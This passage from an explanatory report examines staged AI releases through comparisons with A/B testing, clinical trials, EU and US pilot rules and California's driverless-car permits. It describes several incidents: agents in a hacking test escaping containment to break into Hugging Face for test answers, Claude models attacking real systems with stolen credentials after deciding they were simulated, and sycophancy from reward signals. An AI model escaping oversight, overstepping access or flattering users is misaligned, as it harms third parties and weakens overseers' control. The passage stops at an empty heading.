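At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, regardless of the company's release plans, and calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones. At the High level, the main requirement is sufficient safeguards before deployment.

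In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to rely on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company launches a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. The same applies to some large internal deployments.

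These rules cover whether a company may develop or deploy a model and which safeguards the model needs, but not what the company must learn from its first 20 customers before it admits 20,000. A model could meet every requirement at launch and then reach a hundred million people without another formal decision.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to predict what they would do or to check afterwards whether they kept their word.

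The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company might be more careful in practice than it has promised. They also predate the changes of 2026. All the researchers worked at SaferAI, which helped develop the standard they used. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

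Under the standard they used, once a measure of risk reaches a set threshold, a matching measure of the safeguards must reach its own threshold, or the company pauses. For a browser agent, such a rule might require that attackers given 100 attempts succeed in fewer than 0.5% of settings before Claude can make purchases for more than 10,000 people. Those numbers are illustrative, but with a rule in this form, the team and its critics would both know when the release could widen.

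Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) tells developers to try frontier models in limited, experimental settings before they consider full deployment, and to change their plans according to what they learn. It also asks each developer to set its own criteria for restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending it while the developer fixes a problem, and retiring it. The guidance describes gradual release as a less-explored safeguard whose effectiveness people are still learning about.

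### What staging can achieve

The best argument for staging is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. If a program's owner fixes a flaw in April, nobody can exploit it in the updated program in June, whichever model they use. But owners have to fix the flaws and users have to install the updates, and a head start of under three months may be too short for organisations that update slowly. The number of flaws fixed would be better evidence that the stage had worked than the number found.

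A limited release can also expose faults that internal tests miss. Anthropic ran its browser pilot because its staff couldn't reproduce the range of things people do online. It has since added attacks found through real-world monitoring to those it uses in training.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within days of releasing it, whereas Stability AI couldn't recover Stable Diffusion's weights after releasing them. Withdrawal becomes harder as people come to depend on a model. When OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-5.6, one user complained that it was the only model usable for cybersecurity research, and another said they would cancel their subscription.

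### Objections to staging

One objection is that staging adds little if a company already tests a model thoroughly, leaves a margin for error and watches for misuse, because a narrow release may then reveal no new problems. This is most plausible when the new model is only slightly better than ones the public already has.

The objection rests on too strong an assumption about testing when a release is a big step up in ability. Anthropic's browser safeguards looked strong in November 2025 but much weaker after professional testers wrote better attacks. A company can't know before release which attacks people will think of later.

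A more awkward problem with giving a model to trusted partners first is that they don't try to abuse it. Glasswing's members could show Mythos's abilities and mistakes, but not how well Fable's safeguards would hold against thousands of hostile users, because Fable was a different product with different users. To learn that, Anthropic would need deliberate attacks on the public version, or a second stage with a limited number of ordinary customers.

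A stage can also be too short to show a system's social effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on these effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Google's two weeks with Argon might reveal common faults, but harms that develop slowly would barely have begun to appear.

Staging also favours the customers developers choose. Several of Glasswing's launch partners are among the world's richest companies, and they got a better general-purpose model months before their smaller rivals, as well as a chance to secure their software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, which helps some poorer organisations, but Anthropic still chooses who gets access. Government selection doesn't solve this, and OpenAI said that the process it went through with GPT-5.6 Sol shouldn't become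 the long-term default.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. The board could pick a wider range of users than a company would, and those users could find more kinds of fault. Auditors could also publish unflattering results without fear of losing access to the developer's next model. The board would need secure access to unreleased models and enough expertise to choose quickly, and a developer racing competitors may not want to wait for its decision.

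Competition is also the hardest objection to answer. Holding a model back protects people only until someone else releases one that is about as capable. If a developer waits 90 days and a rival publishes an equivalent model after 30, defenders get a 30-day head start. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2. In 2026 Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and an executive at a security company, made a similar argument about the order that took Fable 5 offline. After reviewing an analysis of research on the model, he said he found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose.

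If he was right, blocking Fable achieved very little. But his argument was about a model that already had safeguards, and it applies less well to the unrestricted Mythos, which Anthropic considered much better than its earlier models at finding flaws. The larger a developer's lead, the more time a restricted stage can provide. The developer usually has to guess the size of its lead, because its rivals may have unreleased models too.

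## Where do comparisons with business experiments fail for AI?

A company that tests a new checkout page usually makes six assumptions. It assumes that its metric reflects what customers value, that a small trial can't do much harm, and that customers have in some sense agreed to take part. It also assumes that it can undo the trial, that the page it tests is the page it will release, and that running many cheap trials is worthwhile in the long run. All six assumptions hold for some AI systems but not for others, and when even one fails, advice borrowed from web companies can mislead.

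### The metric tracks value

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, with good results.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to favor replies that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked helpful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

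The update then went through OpenAI's usual review.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on sessions with expert staff ("vibe checks") | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do | Nothing about sycophancy, which had no launch test |
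| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI released the model because its numbers were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of it. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

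Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies that users reported. The model endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and told another that they were a divine messenger. These reports show how bad the replies could be but not how common they were.

The A/B test failed because it measured approval, and OpenAI had trained the update partly to win approval. Suppose 100 people ask whether to quit their jobs and start a business, and 80 like an enthusiastic answer while 60 like a careful one. The enthusiastic version wins easily, and nobody revises their rating a year later after seeing how the decision turned out. A bigger test would only have measured approval more precisely. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

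Web companies have a milder version of this problem. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studies Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing's engineers care more about long-term use, but they base most decisions on short-term measures because long-term ones barely move during a test. Their main measure is the share of searches in which people find what they were looking for, which is fairly close to what people want from a search engine. When people receive advice, they are much worse at judging whether it is good than at judging whether a search found what they wanted.

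OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them perfectly and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try an update early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged an independent check of them.

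A better metric would let OpenAI's A/B tests detect sycophancy, now that people know to look for it. But the next problem may be one that nobody measures yet, and the only warning may again come from testers who can't say exactly what is wrong. If every uneasy tester had a veto, OpenAI would release very little. A reasonable compromise would be to delay the launch until someone has turned the unease into a specific test. For GPT-4o, staff could have asked the old and new versions the same hundred questions whose honest answers were disappointing.

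### A small trial does little harm

Bing runs hundreds of experiments at once, each with millions of users. According to *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, Bing relies on alerts to find problems instead of heavy testing beforehand. It runs some experiments that make the service worse for a while, because what it learns outweighs the damage. This is sensible when the worst likely outcome is that some people get poor search results for a few days.

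In July 2026, an OpenAI trial with no customers harmed another company. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the wider internet. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AI agents running on these models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) said that the most capable model involved was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Limiting a release to 1% of users would have offered no protection, since this model had no outside users.

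OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot". In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected its agents to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks.

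The problems were concentrated in the test's hardest tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. A smaller trial with easier tasks might have looked safe.

The incident prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment. The earliest incidents dated from April. When Anthropic got in touch in late July, neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

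Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A manager would welcome that error rate in a refund system, where each mistake costs at most $50, but in a hacking test the damage from a single run depends on the systems that run can access.

Both companies could reply that these were failures of containment, and that a properly isolated trial would still be small. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop (2026). Better isolation and live monitoring would have helped in both cases. Giving up such tests would also be dangerous, because developers use them to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

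The reply is convincing, but it changes what "small" means. An organisation has to measure a trial by what the system can reach as well as by how many people use it. A refund pilot with ten customers, a $50 cap and access to a single payment form is small by both measures. The same pilot is no longer small if it can browse the internet and open the shop's whole payments database, even if it still has only ten customers.

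### The people exposed have agreed

Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Web companies rarely ask for specific consent either, but they can usually defend this because little is at stake and customers can leave.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, asks what should replace consent when more is at stake. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits directly. Introducing such a technology is then an experiment on society, even if nobody describes it as one.

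Medical researchers normally need each participant's informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this rule doesn't transfer well to technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology affects, and requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however much others stood to gain. Nobody can inform people about risks that are still unknown, either. An engineering ethics textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested letting a representative group consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel objects that this would be too strict if the group had to be unanimous, and would hardly count as consent if a majority could decide.

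He starts instead from four principles of medical ethics and three codes of research ethics, including the Nuremberg Code, and derives sixteen conditions.

| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the risks while respecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as reasonably possible; expand deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience |
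| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people exposed; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people exposed influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be fair | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, if that's impossible, compensate for it |

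Van de Poel's conditions on autonomy replace individual consent. Even with approval by a democratic body, a majority could sacrifice a few people for its own benefit. To protect those people, van de Poel relies on the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and on the fairness conditions.

The GPT-4o update did poorly by this standard. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't actively announce it, so users had little chance to watch for problems. Utah's prescribing pilot did better, because a state office approved it and injured patients keep their legal remedies. Hugging Face didn't know about the test it was involved in, so it couldn't influence the test or withdraw from it.

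Van de Poel doesn't ask for a public body to approve every software update, which would stop a great deal of harmless work. He says the conditions aren't a checklist, and that a stronger moral reason can override any of them. This makes the framework practical, but it also makes it easy for a company in a hurry to justify skipping a condition.

The comparison with business experiments is most useful for working out who else should have a say. A shop that uses an AI system to handle refunds could tell customers so and let them ask for a clerk instead, which would cost little. Such a notice can't protect the unknown third parties whom a hacking test might affect. They have to rely on containment, and arguably on someone outside the company checking that the containment works.

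### The trial can be undone

OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT's users to the earlier GPT-4o, but the rollback ended nearly five days after the release began. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a million had acted on dangerous advice in those days, the rollback would have come too late for 500 people.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model, as Stability AI found. Removing harmful software can also come too late. In one incident at Anthropic, a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems, and the model had used passwords and keys from one of them to get further into a security company's network.

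Knowledge spreads in a similar way. If a model teaches people a new way to attack a program, they still know it after the developer withdraws the model. But knowledge can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents found and exploited flaws in a piece of software, OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maker so that the maker could fix them. Knowledge that has spread is much less dangerous when a fix exists, but there is no such fix for a recipe for poison.

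Van de Poel describes a broader difficulty, which David Collingridge identified in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, they may depend on it too much to change it. A pilot is a way out of this, because the organisation can learn the effects while the technology is still easy to change. It works only if the organisation keeps a fallback.

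### The system tested is the system released

Large web companies test many changes at once and usually assume that their effects add up. Azevedo and colleagues also assume this in their model, though they acknowledge that changes can interact. The alternative is to test every combination, which for ten changes means 1,024 combinations. In GPT-4o's case, changes that looked good separately seem to have been harmful together. OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but not with any measure designed to detect sycophancy.

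The way people use a model can change too. OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. A flattering model does more damage to someone asking about their medication than to someone asking for a poem, so an old test can underestimate the harm even if the model hasn't changed. Attackers also have a reason to wait, since anyone who can fool a refund pilot with a $50 cap would gain more after the shop raises the cap.

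Search engines also have changing users and patient fraudsters, so these are differences of degree. A more fundamental difference is that a web page works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and an AI model may not. OpenAI's researchers found that one model labelled almost all records of traditional tests as tests. People usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's three incidents the mistake mostly ran the other way, and models treated real systems as part of an exercise:

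- **Claude Opus 4.7** eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real. It carried on each time, and in two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
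- **An internal research model** also began by treating real systems as simulated, but stopped when it realised that its target was real.

The newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against reading much into this because the incidents were isolated and weren't a controlled comparison.

OpenAI's agents made a different mistake about their test. Most of them already had the right answer, but they believed the scoring also checked how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring had no such check, and the attack didn't improve their scores. In both companies' incidents, a false belief about the test affected what the models did. A model's behaviour in a trial is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use if its beliefs about its situation would differ between the two.

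Developers can narrow the gap by testing every new version, replaying real conversations as OpenAI does, and continuing to check a sample of live use after release. They should also treat a decision to widen a release as out of date once the model, its permissions or its users change substantially.

### Many cheap trials pay off

Azevedo and colleagues studied whether a company with many ideas, but a limited number of users to test them on, should run a few large tests or many small ones. They found that the answer depends on how "fat-tailed" the benefits are. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve, so a handful of ideas can account for most of the total gain.

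Their argument has a simple version. Suppose that the chance of an idea having a benefit larger than some large value x shrinks in proportion to x^−α. A smaller α means a fatter tail. A test with n users has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ measures how much individual users vary. The company adopts an idea only if its result is at least five standard errors above average, so it will almost certainly catch any idea whose true benefit (δ) is above about seven. The value of testing one idea is then roughly proportional to:

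∫ δ × δ^−(α+1) dδ, from 7σ/√n upward, which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2)

If α is above 3, the exponent is above 1, so doubling the size of a test more than doubles its value and the company should run a few large tests. If α is below 3, doubling the size less than doubles the value, so the company should try more ideas. The table compares one test with four tests that are each a quarter of the size. The formula is an approximation that works best for small tests.

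| α | Value of a quarter-size test, compared with a full-size one | Value of four quarter-size tests, compared with one full-size test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (thinner tail) | 12.5% | 0.5 times |
| 3 | 25% | The same |
| 1.5 (very fat tail) | 71% | 2.8 times |

Azevedo and colleagues estimated that the tail exponent α was between 1 and 2, based on about 1,505 experiments at Bing. The average test there used about 20 million users, which they concluded was more than necessary. The top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, according to an abstract of the paper quoted in Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), recommends that companies with very fat-tailed benefits test more ideas, possibly with a smaller sample for each.

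This advice depends on the model's assumptions about bad ideas. The company can drop any idea that tests badly, so a terrible idea does no more harm than a mediocre one. The model also excludes gains and losses during the trial, because at Bing they are tiny compared with those after release. Finally, the company is risk-neutral, which means it cares only about the average result. It therefore gains a lot from extreme successes and loses almost nothing from extreme failures.

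The comparison with business experiments fails if a trial can do great harm while it is still running. Suppose each trial costs $10,000 and has a 1% chance of finding an improvement worth $10 million. Each trial then gains $90,000 on average. If each trial also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 million of damage before anyone can stop it, that risk costs $200,000 on average, so each trial loses an average of $110,000.

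If many companies each ran 100 of these trials, about 90% would never have a disaster and would have good reason to think their approach was working. If losses are as fat-tailed as Bing's gains, past losses are also a poor guide to future ones, because the next loss can be bigger than all the earlier ones combined.

Smaller trials solve the problem only if the damage shrinks with the trial. If a trial with a hundredth of the users could do only a hundredth of the damage, or $2 million, the risk would cost $2,000 on average. If the smaller trial could still find the improvement, it would be worth $88,000, and running many of them would still make sense.

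If even a tiny trial can cause the full $200 million of damage, the company should run fewer trials and check each one more carefully beforehand. This is the opposite of the advice for Bing, which could run 20% more experiments if it stopped screening ideas before testing them. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending their results to very different settings, and note that small tests can also help a company avoid an unusually harmful idea.

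### Where the comparison mostly holds

Many AI systems can't do much damage in a trial. If an assistant drafts a poor letter, an employee reads it and rewrites it. If an internal search tool misses a document, the employee can look for it without the tool. The company can switch either tool off within minutes, and the staff know they are using it. A company can reasonably test such tools much as Bing tests new page layouts, by trying many ideas and dropping most of them.

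Refusing to experiment has drawbacks too. In *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*, Kohavi and Thomke (2017) describe an employee's idea in 2012 for changing how Bing displayed advert headlines. It needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority. When Bing finally tested the change, it brought in about $100 million in extra revenue in the US alone. Azevedo and colleagues also report that Bing's engineers find it very hard to predict which ideas will work. A company that discusses proposals at length instead of testing them may therefore be relying mostly on guesses.

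Van de Poel also favours learning by trial, but he writes about much riskier technologies. He argues that nobody can foresee all of a new technology's effects, and that trying to do so can draw attention to dramatic but unlikely dangers, such as "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed everything on Earth. He cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that trying to prevent every risk in advance often leaves people less able to cope with surprises.

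A tool can stop being low-risk without anyone deciding that it should. GPT-4o only produced text, much as a drafting assistant does, but its flattery was dangerous because people might act on it without anyone else checking, including in decisions about their health. An office drafting tool becomes riskier in the same way if staff start asking it whether to report a colleague, or if someone lets it send emails on its own.

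### A test for telling the cases apart

An organisation should start with the worst plausible result of a trial, not the average one, and ask four questions:

1. If the trial were half the size, would the worst loss be roughly half as large?
2. Would someone notice the harm in time, using a measure that the system wasn't trained to improve?
3. Could the organisation put things right for everyone affected?
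4. Could those people refuse to take part, or has a body that can legitimately speak for them approved the trial?

If all four answers are yes, the organisation can treat the trial as an ordinary business experiment. A no to the first question matters most, because the organisation then can't rely on the trial's small size to keep it safe. A no to any of the others is a reason to change the trial before it starts.

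| Case | Does the worst loss shrink with the trial? | Would someone notice in time? | Can the organisation put it right? | Can those affected refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search, limited to files that each employee may already open | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Refund pilot with a clerk's approval and a $50 cap | Yes | Yes, if clerks stay careful | Yes, by paying wrongly refused customers | Only if they can ask for a clerk |
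| GPT-4o update | Mostly | Not from its A/B test | Not for people who had acted on bad advice | Hardly, since OpenAI didn't actively announce it |
| Hacking test with poor isolation | No | No | Only partly | No |
| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | No | Perhaps, but too late to recall it | No | No |

The GPT-4o update is the hardest of these to classify. Testing it on a small group did limit the damage, so by the first answer alone it would have looked like an ordinary business experiment. OpenAI's mistake was to release the update to everyone because the trial had gone well, when the trial couldn't have shown the harm.

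## What do laws and regulators require at each stage?

Regulators, like companies, disagree about whether a pilot should face looser, equal or stricter limits on harm. The US government excuses its own agencies' AI pilots from most of the practices it requires in routine use. The EU lets developers test some unfinished systems on real people, but only with extra protections. Drug and driverless-car regulators ask a different question at each stage, and companies need their permission before selling to the public.

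### The US exemption for federal pilots

OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets the rules for AI use at most US federal agencies. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety, or access to things such as housing, credit and public services. A system can be high-impact even if a person checks its decisions.

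For routine use of high-impact AI, an agency must follow seven practices:

1. Test the system before using it, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Write an impact assessment that compares the system with the existing process. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in how or where people use it.
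4. Train the staff who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public comment, and take account of what they say.

If a high-impact use of AI doesn't comply with the required practices, the agency must safely stop that use. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices.

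A pilot is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's Chief AI Officer must certify it, and the agency must track the certificate centrally. People who may interact with the system must be able to opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the seven practices where practicable.

Because of the last condition, an agency that could easily offer appeals during a pilot ought to offer them. But the agency decides what is practicable, and the memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. A benefits agency with five million claimants could try a system on 2% of them, or 100,000 people, and an official could still call the pilot limited.

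The official who certifies the pilot must also promote AI within the agency. The certificate still has some value because the same official must oversee the agency's risk management, but no independent person has to agree with the certification.

An agency can face more scrutiny for skipping one practice in a routine system than for skipping several in a pilot. To waive a practice for a routine system, the Chief AI Officer must write a risk assessment for that system, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Vought requires none of these steps to certify a pilot.

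Agencies' public inventories give some idea of how often they use the exemption. OMB told agencies to list each AI use, its stage of development and whether it is high-impact, so anyone can count the high-impact pilots. Some of those pilots may follow all seven practices anyway, so the count is an upper limit on how many listed pilots use the exemption. The inventories leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any uses that other agencies may lawfully withhold.

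The inventories are much less useful for checking whether a pilot deserves its exemption. OMB asks agencies for a pilot's start date, so a reader can find long-running pilots, but it doesn't ask for the planned end date, how many people the pilot affects or whether they can opt out. Agencies have to answer the questions about testing, fail-safes and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

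### A pilot with no end date

New York City's MyCity chatbot shows why "limited duration" needs an end date, although it wasn't a federal project. The city launched it as a beta in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All of these are illegal in New York.

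Then-mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong, but argued that the city had to use the technology in the real world to fix its problems. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot if someone is counting the errors and the pilot would end if there were too many. The city instead kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, which are little help to a shop owner who asks because she doesn't know the law. In January 2026, 27 months after the launch, the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down to save money.

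The city could have settled the matter much sooner by running the chatbot for three months and having its lawyers check a random sample of 300 answers for advice to break the law. If they found none, the rule of three would put the rate of such advice below 1%, with 95% confidence. If they found several, the city would have had a reason to stop in early 2024.

### Testing on real people in the EU

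The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants and scoring people's credit. A developer normally has to meet a long list of requirements before anyone uses such a system. Article 60 lets the developer test it on real people first, for a limited time and under a separate set of conditions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite Article 60 as an example of a formal, regulated testing process. The table compares its main conditions with those for a US federal pilot.

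| | US federal pilot | EU test under Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | The agency's own Chief AI Officer | A national regulator, though 30 days without a reply generally counts as approval |
| How long can it last? | A "limited" time | Six months, plus six more if the developer explains why |
| Do people consent? | They can opt in and out when possible | Yes, and they can leave at any time; some police tests are exempt |
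| What if the system is wrong? | Human review and appeals, where practicable | Someone must be able to reverse or disregard its output |
| Who watches it? | Human oversight, where practicable | Qualified people with the authority to oversee it |
| Where is it recorded? | In the agency's central records | In an EU database, part of which is not public |

The developer must also report serious incidents, then reduce the danger at once or suspend the test. It remains liable for any damage the test causes.

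The condition on reversing decisions probably limits these tests the most. Suppose a company tests a system that ranks job applicants. A recruiter can disregard a ranking while the job is open, but once someone else has started work, it is too late to help an applicant the system wrongly ranked last. The company could meet the condition by having recruiters assess every applicant before making an offer, which would protect the applicants but make the test less informative.

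People who consent may not be typical, just as Opower's first sites weren't. Asking for consent is still worthwhile when the system could cause someone to lose a job, but the developer should allow for this possible bias when interpreting the results.

Article 60 doesn't specify what a test must show. After a test, the system must meet the Act's ordinary requirements for high-risk AI, and for most uses covered by Article 60 the developer checks this itself. The article therefore does more to protect people during the test than to control what happens afterward. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting more developers run such tests, including makers of regulated products that contain AI. The proposal dealt mainly with who may run the tests, not with how they must treat participants.

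### What each phase of a drug trial must show

Drug regulators have used explicit stages for decades. The table shows the usual sequence in the US, with approximate figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Phase | People | What the company needs to find out | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Whether the drug is safe enough to continue, and at what dose | About 70% |
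| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work, and what side effects it has | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether its benefits outweigh its harms | 25% to 30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | Whether rarer or slower harms appear in ordinary use | |

These figures imply that about 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Together, the trial phases stop most drugs, unlike the gate meetings that rarely stop a project.

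Clinical trials define success differently in each phase. A phase 1 trial of a cancer drug can succeed even if no tumours shrink, because its main purpose is to find a tolerable dose. A phase 2 trial often measures whether tumours shrink, since researchers can see that fairly quickly. Phase 3 is more likely to measure whether patients live longer. Using the wrong measure for a phase could lead a company to abandon a good drug or sell a useless one.

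The protections for participants are at least as strict at the start, though. Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days in case the agency objects. An ethics board must approve the trial, and participants normally have to give informed consent. The company decides whether to pay for the next phase, but the FDA can halt a trial at any time, and only the FDA can approve the drug for sale.

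Even phase 3 trials can't rule out rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Phase 4 can reveal some of these effects, but by then many more people are taking the drug.

AI tools for doctors don't fit these phases exactly, because the result depends on how doctors respond to the advice. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline by Baptiste Vasey and colleagues, covers the stage between testing a tool on stored data and running a large trial, when a few clinicians use the tool with real patients. Researchers look at its safety, its performance in practice and how people work with it. A group of 151 experts helped choose the guideline's 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones.

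DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting studies, recommends that researchers report errors, any changes they made to the tool during the study, and how often users agreed with the tool. Penda's first review of its tool didn't cover user agreement. DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark and doesn't require anyone to approve the move to a larger trial.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three kinds of permit for self-driving cars. In April 2025 it proposed minimum test distances that companies would have to complete before moving from one permit to the next.

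| Permit | What it allows | Minimum distance first, under the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests on public roads with a trained person ready to take over | None |
| Driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 miles with a driver |
| Deployment | Use by the public | 50,000 miles without a driver |

The proposed minimum for heavy trucks was 500,000 miles at each step. A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs permission from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission.

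These distances are very weak evidence about death rates. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a death only shows that the rate is below 6,000 per 100 million miles, which is over 5,000 times the rate Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in five days. The minimum still helps find common faults, such as stopping for plastic bags, and keeps out companies that have barely tested their cars.

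To test a car without a driver, a company must certify that it has tried the car under controlled conditions similar to those it will face. It must also have a communication link with the car and a plan for dealing with the police. The 2025 proposal added a safety case, the kind of written argument that Google DeepMind's framework requires for some models. With a safety case, the DMV can question the company's reasoning as well as count its miles.

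The DMV can also move a company back a stage by suspending its permits. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and suspended its permits for deployment and driverless testing, though the company could still test with a driver.

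By then Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, far more than the proposed minimum, but the company had been charging for driverless rides across San Francisco for only about two months. Those miles weren't enough to rule out this kind of failure. The DMV responded quickly partly because it had options between doing nothing and banning the company from the roads. The 2025 proposal would go further by letting the DMV limit a company's fleet size, speed, area or driving conditions without suspending its permit.

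### Utah's review thresholds

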